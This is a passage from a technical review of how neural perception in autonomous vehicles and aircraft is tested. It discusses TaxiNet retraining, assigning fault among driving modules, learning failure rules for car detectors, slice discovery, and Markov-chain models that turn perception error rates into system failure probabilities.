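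If each network had about 4,000 test runs, chance could easily explain the difference between 82 and 83 per cent, but not the difference between 3.9 and 0.6 per cent, which is about 156 runs off the runway against 24. The Halton sequence's more even coverage may have filled gaps that the random set left. But each row describes a single trained network, and retraining it on the same images might also change the figures somewhat.

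The intersection failure survived both of these attempts. For the third set, the researchers therefore changed the probabilities of the starting distances.

| Starting distance | Share of images before | Share of images after |
|---|---|---|
| **0–400 m** | 20% | 35% |
| **400–1,200 m** | 40% | 10% |
| **1,200–1,600 m (includes the intersection)** | 20% | 50% |
| **1,600–2,000 m** | 20% | 5% |

The resulting network had the best overall scores. At the intersection, the aircraft rarely left the runway, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere on the runway, it did worse than with the previous two networks. The total number of images had stayed the same, so the stretches from 400 to 1,200 metres and from 1,600 to 2,000 metres had only a quarter as many as before.

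Concentrating on difficult cases does not always have this drawback. In *Scenic*, Fremont and colleagues trained a car detector on more pictures of overlapping cars, again without making the training set larger. The detector then did much better on overlapping cars and no worse on ordinary pictures.

VerifAI could also find the difficult part of the runway without a person reading the plots. The researchers applied cross-entropy sampling to the network trained on random situations. At the start, the sampler chose each 200-metre stretch with a probability of 10 per cent. After about 1,200 runs, the probability was 79 per cent for the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres, 16 per cent for the stretch before it, and 5 per cent for the first 200 metres.

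The researchers also tried adding such failures to the training images of the same network, which had a success rate of 82 per cent. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20 per cent and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. Extra random situations raised the success rate to 85 per cent. Extra images from the distribution that cross-entropy sampling had found left it at 82 per cent, and extra images of the intersection reduced it to 73 per cent. One possible reason for the drop is that the markings are hard to see in the intersection images, so the network may have learned to rely on other features that mislead it elsewhere. The study does not test this explanation, but the result shows that adding counterexamples to a training set can make a system less safe.

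The new networks were trained on X-Plane images of the same situations that the tests covered, with different random values. Part of the rise from 55 to 82 per cent may therefore reflect how closely the training images now matched the tests, and success in a simulator does not guarantee success on a real runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a failure rate of 14 per cent is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing did not intend to deploy. They suggest repeating the whole procedure with more images and a more complex network.

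### Assigning fault among several modules

TaxiNet has two main parts, so replacing one part's output with true values was enough to tell which part was at fault. A self-driving car may have separate modules for perception, predicting other road users' movements, planning and control, and more than one may be wrong in the same run.

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compare every module's output with the ground truth from a simulator. They attribute a failure to a module only if that module made an error and all the others worked correctly throughout. When they ran two existing search methods on the driving system Pylot, 47 of the 98 failures from one method and 190 of the 265 from the other had no single source by this standard. Their own method searches for situations that increase the errors of one chosen module while keeping the others' errors small. It found about 55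 failures due to perception alone, compared with 18 for the best existing method.

On average, between 1 and 45 per cent of the errors in Pylot's modules led to a system failure, depending on the module and on how large an error had to be to count. It is therefore risky to blame a module for a failure just because it was the only one in error. The car might have crashed anyway, for example because another driver ran into it. Rerunning the failure with that module's output corrected, as in the TaxiNet study, would show whether its error caused the failure.

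Both approaches need a simulator that provides the correct answers. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a method for recorded images without correct answers. It checks whether each module's output stays consistent when the image gets worse.

1. Run the system on a picture and record which modules ran and what each one produced.
2. Add fog, snow, blur or noise to the picture and run the system again.
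3. Compare each module's two outputs using a rule chosen for that module. For example, a module that reads speed signs must give the same speed both times.
4. Count the test as a failure if any module breaks its rule.
5. For each module, calculate the share of failed tests in which it broke its rule, then divide by the sum of these shares over all modules.

Suppose 100 tests fail, and the object detector breaks its rule in 80 of them and the sign reader in 40. The shares are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, so the detector gets 0.8/1.2 = 67 per cent of the blame and the sign reader 33 per cent.

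Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle, in which a detector finds signals, signs and other objects and passes some of them to five specialised classifiers. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. In fog, the detector's score was 0.45, the speed-sign classifier's was 0.30 and the main-signal classifier's was 0.10. The detector had the highest score for every type of corruption reported. The scores are hard to interpret because, under the paper's formula, they should add up to 1 for each corruption, but they add up to 0.85 for fog, about 0.10 for one kind of noise, and 1.05 for changes in brightness.

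The rules also affect which module a failure is attributed to. The detector satisfies its main rule if everything it detects in the foggy picture was also detected in the clear one, so it can miss a speed sign in the fog without breaking the rule. The sign reader then has nothing to read, and if the test fails, the algorithm counts this against the sign reader because it ran on the clear picture but not on the foggy one. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause, and propose experiments that intervene in the system as future work. Fremont and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind when they substituted true values.

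Consistency can still be a useful stand-in for correctness when a network is usually right on clear pictures. In a check with three image classifiers, SETA's accuracy estimates were all within two percentage points of the real figures. But a consistency test could miss TaxiNet's shadow problem, because if the shadow is in both the original picture and the foggy one, the network may misjudge the position by the same amount in both and pass. Testing whether adding a shadow changes the estimate could expose the fault, but testers would first have to suspect that shadows were a problem.

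Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, also work from recordings, but of complete failed drives with every module's output. Language models propose which module caused the failure, check each proposal against the recording, and try to distinguish the original error from its later effects. They then compare the module's code with its design documents to find the faulty part. In one real case, a faulty condition in a filter made the prediction module wrongly predict that a nearly stationary vehicle would get in the way, so the car failed to overtake it. On real bugs in the Apollo driving software, the method placed the faulty section of code among its first five suggestions 77.8 per cent of the time. Comparing code with design documents would be of little use for TaxiNet's network, because its response to shadows came from its training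 and not from a faulty line of code.

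## Turning failure cases into rules about the environment

TaxiNet's testers could find its failure conditions by plotting six factors. A road scene with four cars, each with its own model, colour, position and direction, has too many factors to plot. A search may produce hundreds of failed images, and a list of them does not show which shared features matter.

A condition such as "cars nearer than 9 metres on this traffic island" is more useful than a list of failure cases. Engineers can use it to decide which images to collect for retraining or when the car should slow down. They can also test it on new scenes, because it predicts what the detector will do there.

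### From labelled scenes to a rule

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019), Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues developed a method for learning such conditions. They tested it on SqueezeDet, a car detector from 2017, using images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

1. **Describe the scenes.** A Scenic program sets the range of each factor. In the first scenario, a car intrudes over a traffic island 5 to 20 metres from the camera, between 6 am and 6 pm. The program also draws one of 14 kinds of weather, one of 14 car models and a colour.
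2. **Generate images.** The game draws 950 images for learning and 950 for testing. The researchers keep the factor values behind each image and add calculated ones, such as the distance to the other car.
3. **Label the images.** They run the detector and label each image correct or incorrect.
4. **Learn rules.** An algorithm looks for factor values that go with one of the two labels.
5. **Choose a rule.** They pick the one with the highest precision on the test images, which is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the predicted label.
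6. **Try the rule on new scenes.** For rules that predict failure, they add the rule to the Scenic program, generate 500 new images and count the failures.

The label in step 3 depends on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cars detected, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. An image is correct if its score is above 0.8. The table shows the effect of a single mistake.

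| Cars in the image | F1 with one car missed | F1 with one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

An image with four cars counts as correct even if the detector misses one. In the fourth scenario, the missed car could be the one swerving into the camera car's lane.

Kim and colleagues learned the rules in two ways. A decision tree starts with the yes-or-no question that best separates correct from incorrect images, such as whether the other car is more than 11 metres away. It then splits each group with another question, and each path through the tree is a rule. The anchor method is a search, starting from one image, for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same label when the other factors change. Checking this takes many more scenes than the researchers had, so they trained a second model to predict the label from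 the factors and used its predictions instead of running new simulations.

### Rules for SqueezeDet

The table compares each original Scenic program with the best rules. The figures for correct detection come from the test images, and the figures for incorrect detection under a rule come from the 500 new images.

| Scenario | Correct, all scenes | Correct, best rule | Incorrect, all scenes | Incorrect, best rule |
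|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Car on a traffic island** | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| **2. One car partly hides another at a junction** | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| **3. Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead** | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| **4. Nearest of four cars changes lane abruptly** | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the first scenario, the rule for correct detection requires only that the other car's x coordinate on the game's map be at least −198.1. The rule for failure requires an x coordinate of at most −200.76, a distance of at most 8.84 metres and the Pranger car model. Kim and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the detector does worse on nearby cars, but offer no explanation.

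A high failure rate under a rule does not mean that the rule covers most failures. If all 14 models are equally likely, the Pranger rule applies to at most about 7 per cent of scenes. The failures among them make up about 6 per cent of all scenes, while the detector fails in 34.7 per cent, so the rule accounts for less than a fifth of the failures. (The paper puts the rule's coverage of the original scenes at 69 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a single car model.)

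The failure rule for the fourth scenario is far narrower, specifying the models of three cars and ranges for three colour values. Only about one in 180,000 scenes drawn uniformly at random would satisfy it. Applying the rule raised the failure rate more than fivefold, but avoiding those scenes would hardly reduce the total number of failures.

Some conditions in a rule may also be irrelevant. In the second scenario, the rules for success and failure both require a time after 7:30 am and any weather except "neutral", so these conditions cannot explain why the detector succeeds in some of those scenes and fails in others. The rules differ in the distance to the nearer car, above or below 11.3 metres, and the success rule also restricts that car's model.

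### Adding information from inside the network

The method described so far treats the detector as a black box. Kim and colleagues also tried a white-box variant, which uses the network's internal activity. They recorded which neurons in one layer were on or off for each image, then looked for one on-off pattern that best matched the images the detector got right and another that best matched those it got wrong.

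They used these patterns to split each label, correct and incorrect, into two, one for images with the matching pattern and one for the rest. They reasoned that images with the same pattern might succeed or fail for the same reason, which would make a rule easier to find. The final rule still refers only to factors such as distance and weather.

The white-box variant produced the best rule for correct detection in all four scenarios. Its lead over the best black-box rule was 5.1 percentage points in the first scenario but only about one point in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. For failures, the black-box variant was better in three scenarios, with 83.4 per cent against the white-box variant's 49.4 per cent in the third. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the patterns and failure. Patterns for incorrect detection had a support of at most 27.6 per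 cent, compared with 51 to 82 per cent for correct detection.

### Coordinates, pedestrians and other hidden causes

A map coordinate cannot itself affect a detector. In the first scenario the camera stood at x = −209.1, 11 metres along that axis from the rule's limit of −198.1, and the researchers interpret the rule as a condition on distance. But they kept the camera in one place, so a car at a different distance was also on a different part of the island, against a different background. To separate the effects of distance and background, they could have moved the camera and the car together, keeping the distance the same while the background changed.

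A rule also cannot include a cause that nobody recorded. In the second scenario, the game sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera although the Scenic program contained none, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data on these pedestrians, so the rules could not include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchor method did no better than decision trees at finding failures in this scenario.

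Acting on a correlation can make a detector worse. In this invented example, half the pictures show clear weather and half show rain.

| Weather | Share of pictures that are bright | Cars missed in bright pictures | Cars missed in medium pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| **Rain** | 20% | 12% | 10% |

In each kind of weather, brightness makes detection worse. But most bright pictures show clear weather, so overall the detector misses fewer cars in them (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6 per cent) than in medium ones (8.4 per cent). A learned rule would therefore associate brightness with success.

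To predict what happens if software brightens every picture, engineers have to keep the weather as it is:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ_w P(w) × P(miss | bright, w)

Here *w* is the weather, and "do" means that someone sets the brightness rather than observing it. The result is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%, compared with 7% before the change. Setting every picture to medium brightness would reduce it to 6%.

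*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Adjusting the pictures according to the correlation raises the rate of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, whereas adjusting them according to the causal effect lowers it to 5.39 per cent. These probabilities are constructed too, so the example shows that the mistake is possible but not how often engineers would make it. The formula also works only if someone has recorded the common cause, here the weather.

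Another approach is to compare similar cases. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, examined 24,424 simulated pedestrians built from different 3D models, some of which a network recognised less well than others. They paired pedestrians that had different 3D models but were similar in distance, visibility, size and position in the image. If the performance gap disappears within such pairs, the 3D model is probably not the cause. They found that the 3D model caused the lower performance in only some cases. The same check could show whether the Pranger model itself causes SqueezeDet's errors.

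In a simulator, researchers can change the suspected cause directly, as in the TaxiNet shadow experiment. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this idea to crashes by removing obstacles from the scene, rerunning the simulation and checking whether the outcome stays the same.

### Detection failures that do not matter

Kim and colleagues scored single images, so their rules predict detection errors, not collisions. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, a car at 30 mph on a dry road needs 19.5 metres to stop. If its detector loses an obstacle only once it is within 8.84 metres, the car should already be braking, and the loss is harmful mainly if the controller then releases the brakes. Below about 18 mph, the car can stop within 8.84 metres, so failing to detect another car that pulls out just ahead could cause a collision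 that braking would have prevented. Engineers therefore need to check which scenes covered by a rule fall in the system's region of uncertainty.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) suggests that harmful cases can be rare. In a search for perception weaknesses in the Apollo driving system, 11 of 1,200 simulation rounds ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection.

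Rule learning can account for this difference. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns rules from real driving data that includes factors such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. It counts a condition as suitable for driving if perception errors there lead to an acceptably low share of hazards, so a condition with many harmless errors can still qualify.

### Finding failure groups in real images

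Most real images are not labelled with environment factors. Slice discovery searches for groups of images, or "slices", that share a recognisable feature and have a high error rate. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Slice-then-tag methods group failures that look similar to a neural network, then try to describe each group in words. Tag-then-slice methods label every image with attributes such as "night" or "partly hidden", then search for combinations with many errors.

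*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach. Safety experts choose the attributes, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, labels each image. A search program then ranks single attributes and pairs by error rate and group size.

CLIP's mistakes blur the differences between groups. Suppose that it is right about 70 per cent of the people it labels "hat" and 99 per cent of those it labels "no hat", and that the tested network fails on 33 and 4 per cent of these groups. If its errors don't depend on CLIP's, the true error rate for people with hats is

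(0.33 × 0.99 − 0.04 × 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 46%

The researchers estimated CLIP's accuracy by checking 60 images per attribute. They tested the method on 202,599 portraits that already had human labels, using a network that was supposed to recognise a person in each one. The method's top seven groups included all six of the worst groups identified from the human labels. For women with hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent, while the uncorrected estimate was 38 per cent and the corrected estimate was 61 per cent.

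This test is favourable because the attribute list already contained the important feature, hats. Three slice-then-tag methods had no such list, and their top groups overlapped much less with the five worst known groups. The overlap (shared images divided by all images in either group) was at most 0.32.

On road images without a known answer, the method found a group containing 14 per cent of the pedestrians in the BDD100k dataset, with an estimated error rate of 22 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. Weak groups in this and another road dataset often involved partly hidden pedestrians, skin colour and clothing colour. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that these datasets contain many night-time or grey scenes, so lighting may be part of the cause.

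*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate possible reasons for failure, such as "bicycle at night", instead of relying on a fixed list of attributes. The language model also generates reasons from descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each reason, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a reason if the detector's errors become more frequent as the score rises.

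To test GH-ESD, researchers built a benchmark from over 12,000 images, in which experts defined 21 failure groups for object detection. One group consists of bicycles partly hidden by a person, and another of rubbish containers that look like lorries. On average, 7.3 of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a group belonged to it, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2 and 2.8 for an adapted slice-then-tag method.

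GH-ESD's suggestions covered 90 per cent of the known groups, or about 19 of 21, but a language model judged whether the descriptions matched. Of GH-ESD's 102 suggestions, 74 per cent corresponded to a known group. The groups would probably be harder to find in practice, because the researchers had replaced every detector error outside them with the correct answer.

A convincing description can still be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different users drew different conclusions from the same group of images. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the network did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. For example, a method may find 50 cyclists in the rain that the network missed, while the dataset contains 1,000 others in the rain that it detected. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore proposes collecting every image that fits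 the description before measuring the error rate. This serves the same purpose as Kim and colleagues' 500 new scenes, but it cannot test conditions that are missing from the dataset.

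## Computing the risk of system failure from error rates in each condition

A rule such as "the detector fails on nearby cars on this traffic island" describes where a module makes errors, but it doesn't give the probability that a drive ends in a crash. To calculate that, engineers must work out how errors accumulate as the vehicle moves. They can replace the camera and the network with a table of error rates, known as a perception error model, and combine it with ordinary models of the controller and the vehicle. The calculation then needs no images, and it includes the feedback that a labelled test set leaves out.

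### From a confusion matrix to a perception error model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, from 11,108 labelled images. They divided the aircraft's heading into three classes. Here "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline's direction, and "side A" and "side B" mean larger angles on either side, up to 35 degrees. The table gives the number of images, with the share of each row in brackets.

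| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "side A" | Output "side B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| **Side A** | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| **Side B** | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The shares are the perception error model. In symbols,

α(*s*)(*y*) = C(*s*, *y*) / Σ_y′ C(*s*, *y′*)

where C(*s*, *y*) is the number of images with true state *s* and output *y*, and α(*s*)(*y*) is the estimated probability of that output in that state. The model has nine numbers, however large the network is. Overall, TaxiNet classified 70 per cent of the headings correctly, but the rate was 96 per cent for side A and only 52 per cent for side B.

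### From error rates to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a table of probabilities for moving from each state to every other state in one step. The controller *g* turns an output into a command, and the dynamics *f* turn the current state and the command into the next state. The probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is therefore

P(*s*, *s′*) = Σ_y α(*s*)(*y*) × [*f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s′*]

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. So the formula adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that would take the system from *s* to *s′*.

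Suppose a much simplified controller holds its course when the network reports "straight" and otherwise turns the aircraft one class away from the reported side. If the aircraft is straight and the network reports side A, the aircraft turns to side B. If the network reports side A again while the aircraft is on side B, the aircraft turns beyond 35 degrees, which counts as a failure.

| From | To straight | To side A | To side B | To failure |
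|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| **Side A** | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| **Side B** | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

An aircraft that starts straight cannot fail in the first step. The probability that it fails in the second is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3 per cent. Repeating the calculation for 20 steps gives a failure probability of about 50 per cent.

Every failure in this example involves an error from one cell of the confusion matrix, the 211 images in which the network mistook side B for side A. If the network had labelled those images "straight" instead, its accuracy would still be 70 per cent, but the simplified aircraft would never fail.

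### A pedestrian at the roadside

Earlier researchers had used Markov chains to study robots with unreliable sensors, but assumed they already knew the sensors' error probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to take these probabilities from a confusion matrix and use them to calculate the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

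In the paper's example, a car drives along a row of 65 cells. It must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting at the next cell, and must not stop there otherwise. Under an illustrative confusion matrix, the detector correctly identifies a pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports another object with probability 2/15, and reports nothing with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. It slows to a crawl if the detector reports another object and speeds up if the detector reports nothing.

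A car that starts in the first cell at ten cells per step needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, so it has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do. In the last, only "pedestrian" makes the car stop. The probability of stopping in time is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

or about 9 per cent. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) A car limited to one cell per step can stop in a single step, so it needs only one correct output and stops with a probability of 67 per cent. Both cars have the same detector, with a recall of 67 per cent.

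Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. They concluded that maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all the requirements, because there is a trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Engineers can use the chain to compare how the available combinations of precision and recall affect the car.

### TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions

Păsăreanu and colleagues built one model from all of Boeing's images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the images into bright and dark ones and built a model for each. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on the bright images and 53.87 per cent on the dark ones.

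The errors on dark images also followed a pattern that repeatedly pushes the steering in the same direction. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network classified 499 dark images correctly but 621 as centred and turned to side A. For bright images, the figures were 964 and 44. When the aircraft was in the neighbouring band to one side of the centre, the network classified 765 dark images as centred and turned to side A, and only 125 correctly.

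The Markov chain has 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of five position bands and three heading bands, and a failure state that the aircraft cannot leave. The aircraft enters the failure state if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees. The 8-metre limit is looser than the 1.5-metre limit in the earlier simulator tests.

Watson and colleagues calculated the risk in periods of 20 steps, each with constant lighting. For each period they computed two things: a list **b** of the probability of failing from each starting state, and a table **A** of the probabilities of ending the period in each of the other states. For two periods in a row, the list of failure probabilities is

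**b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂

The aircraft either fails in the first period, or survives it and fails in the second, starting from wherever it ended the first. Engineers can reuse **A** and **b** for any sequence of periods, so they need to compute them only once per condition, which took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet.

The next table gives the failure probabilities over two periods. A nominal start means that the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases it can start in any other state, and the figures assume the worst one. The last column gives the failure probabilities for an aircraft that starts in the band furthest to the right.

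| Lighting | Nominal start | Start on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright, then bright** | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| **Bright, then dark** | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| **Dark, then bright** | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| **Dark, then dark** | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| **Pooled images** | 0.307 | 0.399 |

From a nominal start, the failure probability under the pooled model is ten times that for two bright periods and slightly more than half that for two dark periods. An airport that relied on the pooled model would therefore overestimate its risk if it allowed taxiing only in bright light, and would underestimate the risk of runs in the dark if it allowed those too.

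Part of the difference comes from averaging the error rates. Pooling also changes how long each condition lasts. On a real runway, darkness lasts for the whole run, but the pooled chain in effect redraws the lighting at every step. A bright step therefore usually comes soon after a dark one, and the controller can correct the course then.

The pooled figure may still be reasonable as an average over many runs. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent implies that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If 43 per cent of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 = 0.33, close to the pooled figure of 0.307.

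Pooling error rates across conditions can also distort the average risk of failure. Suppose that a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle three times in a row, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of the time by day and 45 per cent at night. If half of all encounters happen at night and misses are independent within each condition, the true crash rate is (0.05³ + 0.45³)/2 = 4.6 per cent. The pooled miss rate of 25 per cent gives only 0.25³ = 1.6 per cent.

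### Left and right turns on a race track

The shape of the road can also be a condition. Watson and colleagues modelled a small autonomous race car in which a neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 lidar readings. The track has straight sections, left turns and right turns, and the car fails if it hits the edge or takes more than 30 steps to complete a section.

| Track sections | Failure probability, nominal start |
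|---|---|
| **Four straights** | 0.00 |
| **Four right turns** | 0.069 |
| **Four left turns** | 0.338 |
| **Right, straight, straight, right** | 0.060 |
| **Right, straight, straight, left** | 0.514 |

When the controller receives correct estimates and the car starts straight, it completes every section safely, so perception errors cause most or all of these failures. Watson and colleagues conclude that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives a counterclockwise one.

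The last row is surprising because a track with one left turn is more dangerous than a track with four. The right turn probably leaves the car in a position that makes the left turn difficult. The failure probability for this track is also almost the same (0.513 to 0.522) for all three starting conditions in the study, as expected if the right turn determined the car's position. An engineer who tested each kind of section separately from a good start would miss this effect.

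Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute figures with caution because the models are highly simplified. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the probabilities themselves.

### A bound for conditions in unknown order

So far the order of the conditions has been fixed in advance, but nobody knows how many bright and dark periods an aircraft will meet. Watson and colleagues therefore derive a limit that holds for any order. They look for a set of allowed starts and a number ε that satisfy two requirements in every condition:

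1. From any allowed start, the probability of failing within the period is at most ε.
2. If the system survives, it is again in an allowed start for the next period.

The system then survives each period with a probability of at least 1 − ε, given that it survived the ones before. Over *k* periods it survives with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^k, so

failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

An "allowed start" here is a restriction on probabilities rather than a single position. The paper's example is a system with two ordinary states and one condition.

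| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **State 2** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A start is allowed if neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst allowed start has probability 0.7 of being in state 1 and 0.3 of being in state 2, which gives

ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17

The paper gives 0.15, which is too low. The second requirement does hold. After one period from the worst start, the surviving systems are in state 1 with probability 0.48/0.83 = 0.58 and in state 2 with probability 0.42. From the opposite extreme, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.63.

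Over two periods, the corrected bound is 1 − 0.83² = 0.311. The exact failure probability from the worst starting condition is 0.17 + 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.301, slightly below the bound. With ε = 0.15, the bound would be 0.278, which is lower than the exact probability.

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark periods, Watson and colleagues found a valid set of starts with ε = 0.306. The resulting bound on the probability of failure is 0.52 after two periods and 0.97 after ten, so it provides little reassurance. The bound also doesn't apply to some nominal starts, which the set excludes. From the worst of these, the probability of failure after two dark periods is 0.551, which exceeds the bound of 0.52.

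The result for the race car is more useful. The smallest ε the researchers found is 0.74 if the track can include left turns, 0.13 if it has only right turns and straights, and 0 if it has only straights, however long it is. But the bound for four sections without left turns is 1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43, whereas the calculated risk of four right turns from a nominal start is 0.069. If engineers know the order of the conditions, they should calculate the risk for that order instead of using the bound.

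### Conditions chosen by experts

Watson and colleagues assume that an expert can list the conditions and supply images for each. Their analysis averages away any differences within a condition, just as the pooled model averaged away the difference between bright and dark. For example, TaxiNet has trouble with shadows on clear afternoons. Those images would presumably count as bright, so the risk of 0.030 could hide a group of runs with a much higher risk. The rule-learning methods in the previous section could help by suggesting which conditions to separate.

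Gradual changes are harder to divide into conditions. Dusk lies between bright and dark, and the network's error rates may change throughout it. Watson and colleagues leave such continuous changes to future work.

The model also has to divide positions into bands. It treats all positions within 1.6 metres of the centreline as the same state, so it uses the same error rates for TaxiNet at 0.1 metres as at 1.5. Narrower bands would be more accurate, but each would contain fewer images.

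### States with few or no images

Every combination of state and condition needs its own set of images. With 15 states and two lighting conditions, Boeing's 11,108 images average 370 per combination, and rare positions may have far fewer.

A count of zero is especially risky because the chain then assigns the event a probability of zero. TaxiNet never mistook side A for side B in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. In the simplified example, that error would make an aircraft already on side A fail.

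A whole row of the table can also be missing. In the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, Badithela calculated a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre range of distance, using a lidar detector and the nuScenes driving dataset. The detector recognised 60 to 66 per cent of pedestrians in each range up to 40 metres. The matrix for 41 to 50 metres contains no pedestrians, so it gives no detection rate. Early detection may matter most at that distance for a fast car.

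Simulation makes it easier to collect data for conditions that lack it. For the race car, Watson and colleagues generated 1,000 lidar readings for every state in every kind of track section, and a second set of the same size for testing. The resulting error rates are accurate for the simulator, but not necessarily for a real car.

### Errors that are not independent

At every step, the Markov chain draws a new output that depends only on the current state and condition, so in this model an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next any more likely. Real errors can persist for as long as an object is in view, as in the earlier example of reflective paint.

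Assuming that the detector's outputs are independent makes the risk look too low if a crash requires a long run of misses, but it can also make the risk look too high. The fast car in the pedestrian example needs ten suitable outputs in a row to stop, which has a probability of only 9 per cent if the outputs are independent. If the detector instead gave the same output throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that output was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 67 per cent. Engineers therefore have to check whether their system is more sensitive to long runs of errors or to isolated ones before they treat the independence assumption as cautious.

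Păsăreanu and colleagues' proposed safeguard for TaxiNet also depends on the assumption that images are independent. Before using an image, the system checks whether the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with correct answers. In the test data, 82.1 per cent of images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. If images were independent, the probability of three failures in a row would be 0.179³, or 0.6 per cent. But the next image shows almost the same runway in the same light, so it may well fail for the same reason, and the system would stop much more often than the model predicts.

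The thesis chapter similarly treats detections of separate objects as independent by multiplying their probabilities. The lidar detector failed to recognise 37 per cent of pedestrians overall. For two pedestrians side by side, multiplying gives a 14 per cent chance of failing to recognise both. If the same obstruction hid both, the chance could be as high as 37 per cent.

The chapter also leaves out tracking software, which can keep one missed frame from changing the car's plan. The calculated probabilities of meeting the requirements fell far short of the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of such systems. Badithela attributes this partly to the lack of tracking and partly to the detector's use of lidar alone.

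Separating conditions removes some of the dependence between errors, because errors with a shared cause, such as darkness, then appear as a higher error rate in that condition. Engineers can also add memory of the previous output to the state, using one set of error rates after a correct output and another after a wrong one. They would need recorded sequences instead of single images, and enough of them for every combination of condition and previous result.

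### Allowing for uncertain error rates

Even if all these assumptions hold, the error rates are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues address this by giving the counts to a program that calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability of the whole system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also allows for differences within a state, using the example of an emergency brake whose detection rate depends on the distance to the obstacle.

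1. **Divide the distances into bins.** Each bin, for example 20 to 25 metres, becomes one state of the perception error model.
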